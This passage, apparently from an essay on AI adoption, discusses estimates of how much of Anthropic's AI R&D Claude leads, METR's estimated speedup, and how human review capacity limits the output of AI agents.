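AI development is a second case, and it involves more adoption than it first appears to. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of three measures that AI companies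 should make public.

According to 凤凰网, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Claude was improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to Claude itself. Claude led almost none of the work in February, so much of its contribution over the year must have come from helping employees with work they led. Those employees had to adopt the tools first, but they all worked at one company, which had strong reasons to adopt them quickly.

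Few organisations build the most capable models, so a tool can change the pace of AI development without spreading far. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 15.2% of research sessions on Claude Code. Their work reaches other fields when a company releases a better model, which can raise k for every existing user even if adoption has stopped growing.

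People can still limit output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose as the same employees adopted new tools. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they began building tools to keep track of the agents instead. An Anthropic researcher quoted by 凤凰网 said that code had long since stopped being a bottleneck, and that the remaining ones were ideas and computing power.

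AI agents in a laboratory science would also have to wait for contract laboratories to run their experiments. But their work might reach biologists who never use AI or spend time learning the software, for example as a published protein with test results.
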